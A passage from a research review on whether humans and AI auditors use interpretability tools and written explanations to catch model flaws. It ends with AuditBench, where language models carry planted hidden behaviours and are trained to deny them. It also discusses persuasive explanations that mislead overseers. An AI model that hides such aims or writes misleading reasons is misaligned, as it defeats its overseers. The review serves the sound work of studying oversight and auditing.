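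Someone who knew a model's weights and could do unlimited calculation would never need to see its activations, since they follow from the weights and the text. Readings of activations are useful because real overseers know and can calculate far less. A person who cannot guess an essayist's native language might gain a lot from a reading that reveals it, but could also ask a stronger model to infer it from the essay. An overseer of the most capable model available has no stronger one to ask, so readings of its internals could be more useful than these experiments on smaller models suggest.

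## When people are shown which inputs drove a model's decision, do they use it?

People make some use of displays of a model's internals, but rarely enough to catch a flaw that the model's outputs don't reveal. Most of the experiments use feature attributions or simple models whose workings are fully visible. These tasks differ from auditing a language model, but they do test human judgment.

A person who gains nothing from an attribution map may have ignored it, misread it, or read it correctly when the map itself was wrong. Few experiments can distinguish these three cases.

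### Testing dog-breed classifiers

The most direct early evidence that people fall back on outputs comes from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a study of image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells such models. More than 80% of the participants had some experience with machine learning.

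Participants saw pictures of dogs from four breeds at a time, each with the model's label and an attribution map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason, either from a list of four or in their own words.

The maps came from three methods. Gradient maps show how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

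The testers rated five models:

- an ordinary model
- a model trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs
- a model trained with random labels
- a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values
- an ordinary model shown breeds that were not in its training data

The last three models gave wrong labels, so anyone who could recognize the breeds could reject them without looking at a map. But the researchers tested the model that relied on backgrounds using pictures with the same backgrounds, so its labels should mostly have been right, and the maps were the main evidence against it.

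| Mean rating with | Ordinary model | Model relying on backgrounds | Model trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | not reported |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | 1.94 |

Testers clearly rejected all three models that gave wrong labels, and they mostly cited the labels as their reason. When the model relied on backgrounds, most testers with each type of attribution map said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Yet their ratings of this model varied widely, and some still recommended selling it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the model's predictions, even when they had attribution maps.

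### How much did the testers neglect the maps?

The testers seem to have given the maps more weight than this conclusion implies. They rated the model that relied on backgrounds 1.8 points lower than the ordinary one when shown SmoothGrad maps, and 1.5 points lower when shown Gradient maps. Those are large differences on a five-point scale for a model whose labels looked right.

The study had no group without maps, so some of the drop could have come from the odd backgrounds in the pictures. But the same model scored 1.98 with SmoothGrad and 3.05 with Integrated Gradients. If the pictures and labels were comparable, the maps rather than the backgrounds must have caused that difference.

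Relying on labels was also a sensible way to judge the models that gave wrong ones. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to distinguish birds from dogs after mislabeling some of the training pictures. The maps for those pictures looked much the same as the maps from a model trained with the right labels, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A tester would have learned very little from the maps in such a case.

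The maps were much more informative about backgrounds. When the researchers trained another model on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, all 15 attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background. So the maps in the main study were probably valid for the one model where testers most needed them. The reasons testers gave suggest that most of them read the maps correctly. Testers seem to have lacked the confidence to reject a model because of a map alone.

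Those reasons are not measured weights, however, and testers may have misreported what influenced them.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary accuracy tests would catch a model with corrupted weights, because it gives wrong answers. Explanations are most needed for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. By that standard, only one of the five dog-breed models was a real test of whether people use attributions.

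Adebayo and colleagues also note that most people know something about dogs. A tester who couldn't judge the labels might have relied more on the maps. This matters for AI oversight because overseers will increasingly have to judge answers they can't check themselves.

### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told a random half of the participants that the models might rely on spurious signals, which are features of a picture that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. They told the other half nothing.

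Participants rated how likely they were to recommend models that classify dog breeds for deployment. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced the model's answer, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the model's output is to a concept chosen by the user. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings on a five-point scale, where higher means more willing to recommend the model.

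| Evidence shown | Sound model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated the flawed model at least as highly as the sound one. The maps therefore seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw the influential training pictures gave both models the same lukewarm rating, so the pictures did not help them tell the models apart.

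TCAV's advantage may be that users can see directly from a named concept's score that the model depends on it, whereas they have to work out what the bright pixels in a saliency map mean. But someone has to think of a concept before TCAV can test it, and the scores for other concepts did not reveal that anything was wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't check whether participants could read the displays, so we can't tell whether participants ignored them or misread them. But their results do give a good reason to distrust the maps. They compared the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the spurious signal. On dog pictures with an added text tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 for similarity to this ideal when the model relied on the tag, and 0.73 when it did not. A person could correctly see that the map highlighted the tag and still not know whether the model used it. The logit lens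 had the same weakness in Pando.

Maps were also much less useful for a flaw that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur in the background. And a map can only highlight a tag in a picture that contains one. Such cases can be rare. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a model's training data, which taught the model to treat the word as a sign of praise. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews could reveal the flaw, so someone checking a random sample of explanations might never see it.

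### When the highlighted flaw is obvious

Attributions have helped people when a model's flaw was easy to see. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and then showed them which parts of each picture had led to the prediction. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

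The highlighted regions were valid, and nearly everyone who saw them could say what was wrong. The students saw the same predictions twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time even without the highlighting. Even so, this is good evidence that people will change their verdict because of an attribution. The flaw was unusually easy to recognize, because the highlighted regions showed snow and hardly any of the animal.

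### Seeing the whole model

In experiments with transparent models, people see the actual calculation, so the explanation's validity is not in question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

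Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. Some could also see the model's weights, while for others it was a black box. The model used either two features or eight. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had evidently understood it. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though for ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions.

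The experiment tested oversight with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because it added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they encountered the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the message, but did about as well as the others when they received it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

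These experiments come closer than most to separating people who misread an explanation from people who understand it but don't use it. The explanation was exactly right, and people with the two-feature model could use it to predict what the model would do, but they didn't use it to check whether the model was wrong. To do that, they would have had to notice that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, which the weights alone don't show.

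The researchers, however, did use the weights to find the model's weakness. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor searching for flaws is more like those researchers than like participants who wanted a good price estimate. Transparency may therefore help auditors with enough time and expertise more than these experiments suggest.

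### Clinicians and biased models

Experts don't necessarily do better with image explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) had 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models in the experiment were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

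Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from that baseline were:

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased models highlighted regions that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so they could have warned clinicians. They reduced the harm by only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with a modest benefit or none, but the explanations did not protect most clinicians from the biased predictions. The experiment can't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlighted regions, failed to understand them, or noticed them and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

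Another medical experiment found little benefit from explanations when the AI was mostly helpful. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from the extra look at the scan.

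The neurosurgeons' result is weaker evidence of neglect than the result with biased models, because a map that supports a good model's answer may add little predictive information beyond the answer itself.

### When explanations make bad advice more persuasive

An explanation might also make people trust the system more without checking whether its answer is right. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) by asking 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgment, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. A random half also saw SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature, such as the car's age, pushed the model towards its answer.

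The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half the advice in the experiment was wrong. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. They received no feedback, so they couldn't learn how unreliable the advice was.

Participants who felt they understood the AI's reasoning trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. With those attitudes held constant, however, participants who felt they understood the AI made fewer such switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people examine advice but also makes them more willing to defer to it.

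The evidence that explanations caused these effects is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's feelings of understanding or trust. People who tend to trust computers might report more of both and also follow more bad advice. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with switching to a wrong answer (0.11) or to a right one (0.04). With 200 people, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

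So the experiment doesn't show that SHAP values made people's decisions better or worse, or whether participants could have spotted the bad advice from the charts. A chart that accurately shows why the model gave a wrong answer reveals the error only to someone who knows enough about car prices to see that the reasons are bad.

### What people do with attributions

To tell whether people ignore an explanation or misread it, researchers need to know how people reason with it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI model's answers, such as whether a wine was of high or low quality. Some saw signed attributions, bars showing how strongly each feature counted for or against an answer. Others saw importance scores, which left out the evidence against the model's answer.

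With signed attributions, the students all learned to add up the bars, at least roughly. With importance scores, some looked at the most important features and recalled similar cases, while others tried to work out which answer each feature supported. A few misread the scores by looking for patterns in them without considering the features' values, which determine how important each feature is.

Some participants gave up on the explanations. One student had used the importance scores a lot but decided that they "didn't really make sense", because following them sometimes led to wrong predictions. The student had tried to use the evidence, although to an observer this would look like neglect.

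The researchers then ran a larger online experiment with 335 people and three datasets. People predicted the AI's answers best when they could see signed attributions. Those who had trained with either kind of explanation also tended to do better after the researchers took it away, so they had learned something about the model. This is one of the clearer cases where attributions helped.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred how participants had reasoned by fitting computer models of different strategies to their answers. When importance scores were on the screen, participants seem to have ignored them more often than they misread them as the features themselves. Ignoring the scores was the best-fitting strategy in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the data, compared with 3% to 7% for misreading them this way. These estimates are rough, since each rests on only 18 answers, and about 14%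 of participants best fitted a model of random guessing.

The experiment probably understates how often people misread attributions, because the researchers excluded another 165 people, about a third of everyone they recruited, for failing a comprehension test. The task was also easier than oversight. Adding up signed attributions nearly reveals what the model will answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

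The best format also depends on the model. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared lists of weights with decision trees in an experiment with 340 people. Weights helped more with a model of wine quality, where features had roughly additive effects. Trees helped more with a model that judged whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were less regular. In both cases, people found it harder to say which change to an input would alter the answer than to predict the answer. Auditors often need to do the harder task because they want to know what a system would do in other circumstances.

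### People who have seen a language model's internals

Very few experiments have shown people the internals of a language model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) comes closest. It tested a web application, ELIA, on 18 computer science students. ELIA displays three analyses of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters.

One page is a heat map of how much each word in the prompt influenced each word of the reply. Another compares the model's activations with those for known types of task, such as summarizing or naming capitals. The third traces how internal features influence each other from layer to layer. A second AI model explains each chart in ordinary English.

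For the prompt "The capital of France is", the heat map shows that "France" had the most influence, and the second page places the prompt near other questions about capitals. The third page shows features related to grammar and countries in the early layers and to geographical knowledge in the later ones.

The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, students with intermediate experience 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that the written explanations helped novices score nearly as well as the others. The students found the heat map the hardest page to use.

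That is plausible, but the study can't establish it because every student had the written explanations, which left no comparison group. With only 18 students and nearly perfect scores, the study would probably also have missed a real difference between novices and experts. The students may have answered from the English text and paid little attention to the charts.

An automatic check confirmed 87% to 100% of the explanations' claims against the underlying data, depending on the type of analysis. But the AI model that wrote the claims also checked some of the vaguer ones. A claim can also match a chart that gives a misleading picture of how the language model works.

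Of the displays in these experiments, ELIA's come closest to what an auditor of a language model would see. The high scores suggest that people without special training can follow a simplified account of a model's internals. But none of the students had to decide whether the model was reliable, and none saw a case in which the internals contradicted its answer, so the study does not show whether people would act on such evidence.

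## Do a model's written reasons help people catch its errors, or only persuade them?

Most people who check a language model have only its written reasons, either a reasoning trace or an explanation it writes afterwards, and no charts like ELIA's. An overseer who relies on these reasons is still relying on outputs, even though the reasons look like a view of the model's workings.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's computation, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to an overseer, because a bad argument for a wrong answer can expose the error even if the argument played no part in producing the answer.

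### How to tell information from persuasion

An explanation is informative if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and merely persuasive if it makes them accept more answers of both kinds. Researchers can tell the difference only by measuring acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

Suppose a person checks 100 answers, half of them wrong:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct verdicts |
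|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Informative explanation | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 55 | 75 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 20 answers without improving anything. In lens-model terms, the person relies heavily on a cue with no validity.

Overall accuracy can hide this. If the AI were right 90 times out of 100 and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the persuasive explanation would raise the person's correct verdicts from 60 to 76, because accepting more answers helps when most are right. But the person would also accept six of the ten wrong answers instead of four. An overseer's job is mostly to catch those ten, so an explanation that makes oversight worse could look helpful in a study that reports only accuracy with a good model.

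### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both rates when people could rarely check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

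Five groups of 25 people were each shown something different: the answer alone, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments on both sides. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
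|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so by the test above the traces were informative. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four points. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and one-sided explanations raise acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right, but their figures don't support this for traces.

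The study is also too small to settle the ranking. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so two groups must differ by roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gains on right answers for traces and one-sided explanations are about that large, but people shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers only seven points less often.

The strongest sign of persuasion comes from participants' ratings of how helpful each trace was, which they gave after each judgment. The published percentages imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. They therefore told right answers from wrong ones almost entirely in cases where they found the trace unhelpful. Some participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they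 had already rejected the answer, and the ratings can't settle which came first. Even so, an overseer's feeling that a trace has made everything clear is probably weak evidence that the answer is right.

People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though DeepSeek V3 had written those explanations independently of R1's reasoning. They said the same of the traces in 56.5% of cases.

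### Arguments on both sides

When participants found the two-sided explanations helpful, they accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, a much better pattern than the one for traces. Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) similarly proposes using language models as devil's advocates that challenge an AI system's explanations. It notes that studies of written explanations often lack convincing evidence that the explanations help people detect errors better than the outputs alone do.

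Showing readers arguments for and against an answer can only help if the objections to wrong answers are more convincing than the objections to right ones. A language model can write an objection to anything, and if all its objections are equally convincing, readers will become more doubtful of every answer. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because participants who saw both sides accepted slightly more right answers than the group that saw no explanation. But the objections are also model outputs, and an overseer who can't assess the original argument may not be able to assess the objection to it.

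### The formats people prefer

Developers can present the same reasoning in many formats, and they may be tempted to choose the one users like best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 participants in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic problems in all six formats, and kept only the 27 problems where every version reached the right answer. For nine of these, they then inserted a single error into some of the traces, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise.

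Participants looked for errors in a mixture of sound and altered traces. A false alarm means reporting an error in a sound trace.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Inserted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
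| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants most often chose the series of subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They did locate errors well with it, but it also produced the most false alarms.

The mismatch is less striking than it first appears. Plain reasoning, which did best on both measures, also tied for second in overall preference, and participants most often chose it as the format that made errors easy to notice. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% reflects only a few judgments. The researchers also inserted factual errors into only two of the six formats, the subproblems and the template, so the errors people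 were looking for differed somewhat between formats.

A larger obstacle to applying this result to oversight is that a model with a hidden aim could write a trace without a mistake that contradicts the rest of it. An inserted miscalculation does create such a contradiction, so a patient reader can find it.

### When explanations help people recover

The best evidence that written reasons can help comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The students saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question, which was right on six questions and wrong on four. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, a third also saw explanations by a human expert, and a fourth also saw the probability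 the model gave to each option.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often students chose the AI's answer when it was right (agreement) and how often they chose the right answer when the AI was wrong (recovery).

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
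| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations raised both figures, which persuasion alone can't do. Students who read them were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. A student who rejects a wrong answer but then picks another wrong one does not count as recovering, so in some of the 52.5% of cases without recovery, the student may have noticed something was wrong.

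This result deserves as much weight as the discouraging ones, but this study was small too, with 20 students in each group. Recovery succeeded in 38 of 80 chances, compared with 22 of 80. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The advantage in accuracy is large and held up against each of the other groups.

Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

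In the second, with 100 students, those who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences in recovery among the groups with AI help were not statistically significant. The groups also saw different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers and explanations, while a specialized image model produced the probabilities, so one system's errors may have been easier to spot. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was first titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and a revision in August dropped the word "persuasion" altogether. Readers who know only the first version may think the 16.2% result is firmer than it is.

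### Why the results differ

The tasks differ most obviously in whether readers could check the reasons. An LSAT question contains every premise needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of an explanation with the passage. A high-school graduate can't easily do that with a derivation in advanced physics. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely improve decisions unless they help people verify the answer. Palod et al. and Lim et al. both build on this argument.

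Two other experiments fit this account. In a *Nature Medicine* study of skin images that DHInsights describes, a language model's explanations improved participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. People who don't know what a dangerous mole looks like can't judge whether an explanation of the diagnosis is correct.

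Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

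GPT-4o had only the facts that participants could already see, so its explanations could add little, just as a reading of a model's internals adds little if it repeats the transcript. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance the most, but the increase seemed to taper off with the extreme versions, which people also took longer to respond to. Overseers may be wary of obviously persuasive explanations but not of calm, reasonable ones.

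Some of the persuasive effect may not depend on what the reasons say. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which used AI judges instead of people, found that the mere presence of text made the judges more confident.

But the ability to check can't be the whole explanation. The visual puzzles also included all the information needed to check an answer, and written reasons did not help there. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to translate sentences back into shapes, whereas LSAT questions and explanations are both in words. In Palod and colleagues' study, the traces also helped on problems that participants said they could not solve, where accuracy was 58.9% with a trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. On the few problems that participants said they knew, they did best with no explanation.

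The quality of the explanations probably matters too. ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, sometimes miscounted the shapes in the puzzles until the researchers supplied the numbers. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations also helped more than the experts'. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments differ in task, model and readers, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

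An auditor looking for a hidden aim is in a worse position than the LSAT students, because the transcript doesn't contain all the premises. The explanations in these experiments also came from models that had no incentive to mislead. Pando's AI predictors did slightly worse with explanations from models trained to give false ones, and no comparable test has yet used human readers.

### Screening real proposals

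A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs a competition for ideas to address social problems, tested written reasons in a setting closer to professional work. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 real submissions. Some worked alone, some received a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some received both the recommendation and the model's reasons for it.

In an early analysis in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane (2025) found that written reasons made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI on objective criteria, but made people follow it 12 percentage points more often on subjective ones. In mouse-tracking data, people who engaged more deeply with a recommendation to reject a proposal on objective grounds overruled it more often, especially when they could read the reasons. This fits the LSAT result, since an objective criterion gives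 readers something to check.

A newer version of the research is less favourable to explanations. It concludes that recommendations without reasons "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw reasons, compared with 54% for those who never saw its recommendations. The reasons had their main effect when the AI advised rejection. Evaluators who saw them then rejected more of the proposals that a panel of four experts thought worth advancing, and correctly overruled the AI less often.

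Measuring total agreement would not have revealed this harm, because the reasons mostly changed which recommendations people followed rather than how many. "Wrong" here means only that the four experts on the panel disagreed with the recommendation, and their opinion doesn't establish which proposals would have succeeded. The researchers suggest that future systems could show reasons both for and against each proposal, as Palod and colleagues did, but have not tested this in screening.

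### When the sources are one click away

People may lean on written reasons partly because checking anything else takes effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict and two source documents that they could open in the same window. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of how certain the AI was, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

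Participants used the verdict in 71% to 76% of cases when it was right and in 32% to 39% when it was wrong. The differences between the groups were not significant, so the explanations did not clearly persuade or inform participants. Participants seem to have relied mostly on the sources. They reported using them in 68% of decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

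Participants checked the documents less when they had an explanation. Those without one opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The reduced checking did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents. One participant described using the explanations to "spot errors in the AI's logic". The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations instead of the sources, so an auditor who starts out trusting a system may see less of the evidence against it.

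The two kinds of explanation also allow a rare comparison between ordinary written reasons and reasons tied to the model's workings. The researchers got the explanations of verdicts simply by prompting the model to justify its answer. For the explanations of certainty, they first identified which agreements and conflicts between passages had influenced the model's certainty, then had the model describe them. The explanations of certainty therefore contained a little interpretability evidence, though it concerned how the model had read the documents, not any hidden aim.

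Warren and colleagues expected the explanations of certainty to reduce reliance on wrong verdicts, but found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation. Some participants found the explanations of certainty confusing. In one example, the AI judged a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty, and two of the three reasons it listed were reasons to be less sure.

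## Do AI auditors make better use of the same tools?

AI auditors also have trouble using interpretability evidence to reach better verdicts. In the largest set of experiments, tools that read or alter a model's internals helped an AI auditor with some models and hurt it with others. The most successful tools used only the model's outputs.

An AI auditor starts each run with no memory of the last one, so unlike a person, it can repeat an audit after finding the answer. Researchers can therefore run it on the same model with and without a tool and attribute the difference in success to the tool. They can also collect hundreds of verdicts, which would be far too expensive with people.

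### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents confessed at this stage on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. So the researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method, KTO, that also penalizes confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination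 of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and change the target's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers tested it with chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools. They ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every target, for 11,648 audits in total.

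This test is easier than a real audit because something was hidden in every model and wrong guesses carried no penalty. The results therefore can't show whether a tool would lead an auditor to wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Which tools helped

Three of the output tools got the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. With prefilling, the auditor wrote the first words of the reply and the target continued. User sampling made the target write the user's message, and text completion made it continue raw text outside any conversation. Each also had a scaffolded version, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and the auditor received all the results at once. The remaining output tool provided 50 transcripts, with summaries, from Petri, a separate auditing program.

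The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a fixed direction, such as one associated with honesty, to the model's activations as it replies. It is borderline interpretability evidence, because the auditor reads ordinary text from an altered model.

| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
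| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with the five internal tools |
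|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger (KTO) | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger (KTO) | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four types of target, the internal tools made almost no difference, largely because honesty steering lowered the average. The published figures imply that the other four internal tools averaged 38% or 39%, slightly better than chat alone but far below the scaffolded output tools. Each row covers only 14 models, so a tool that always found a behaviour it had previously never found would raise its average in that row by seven points.

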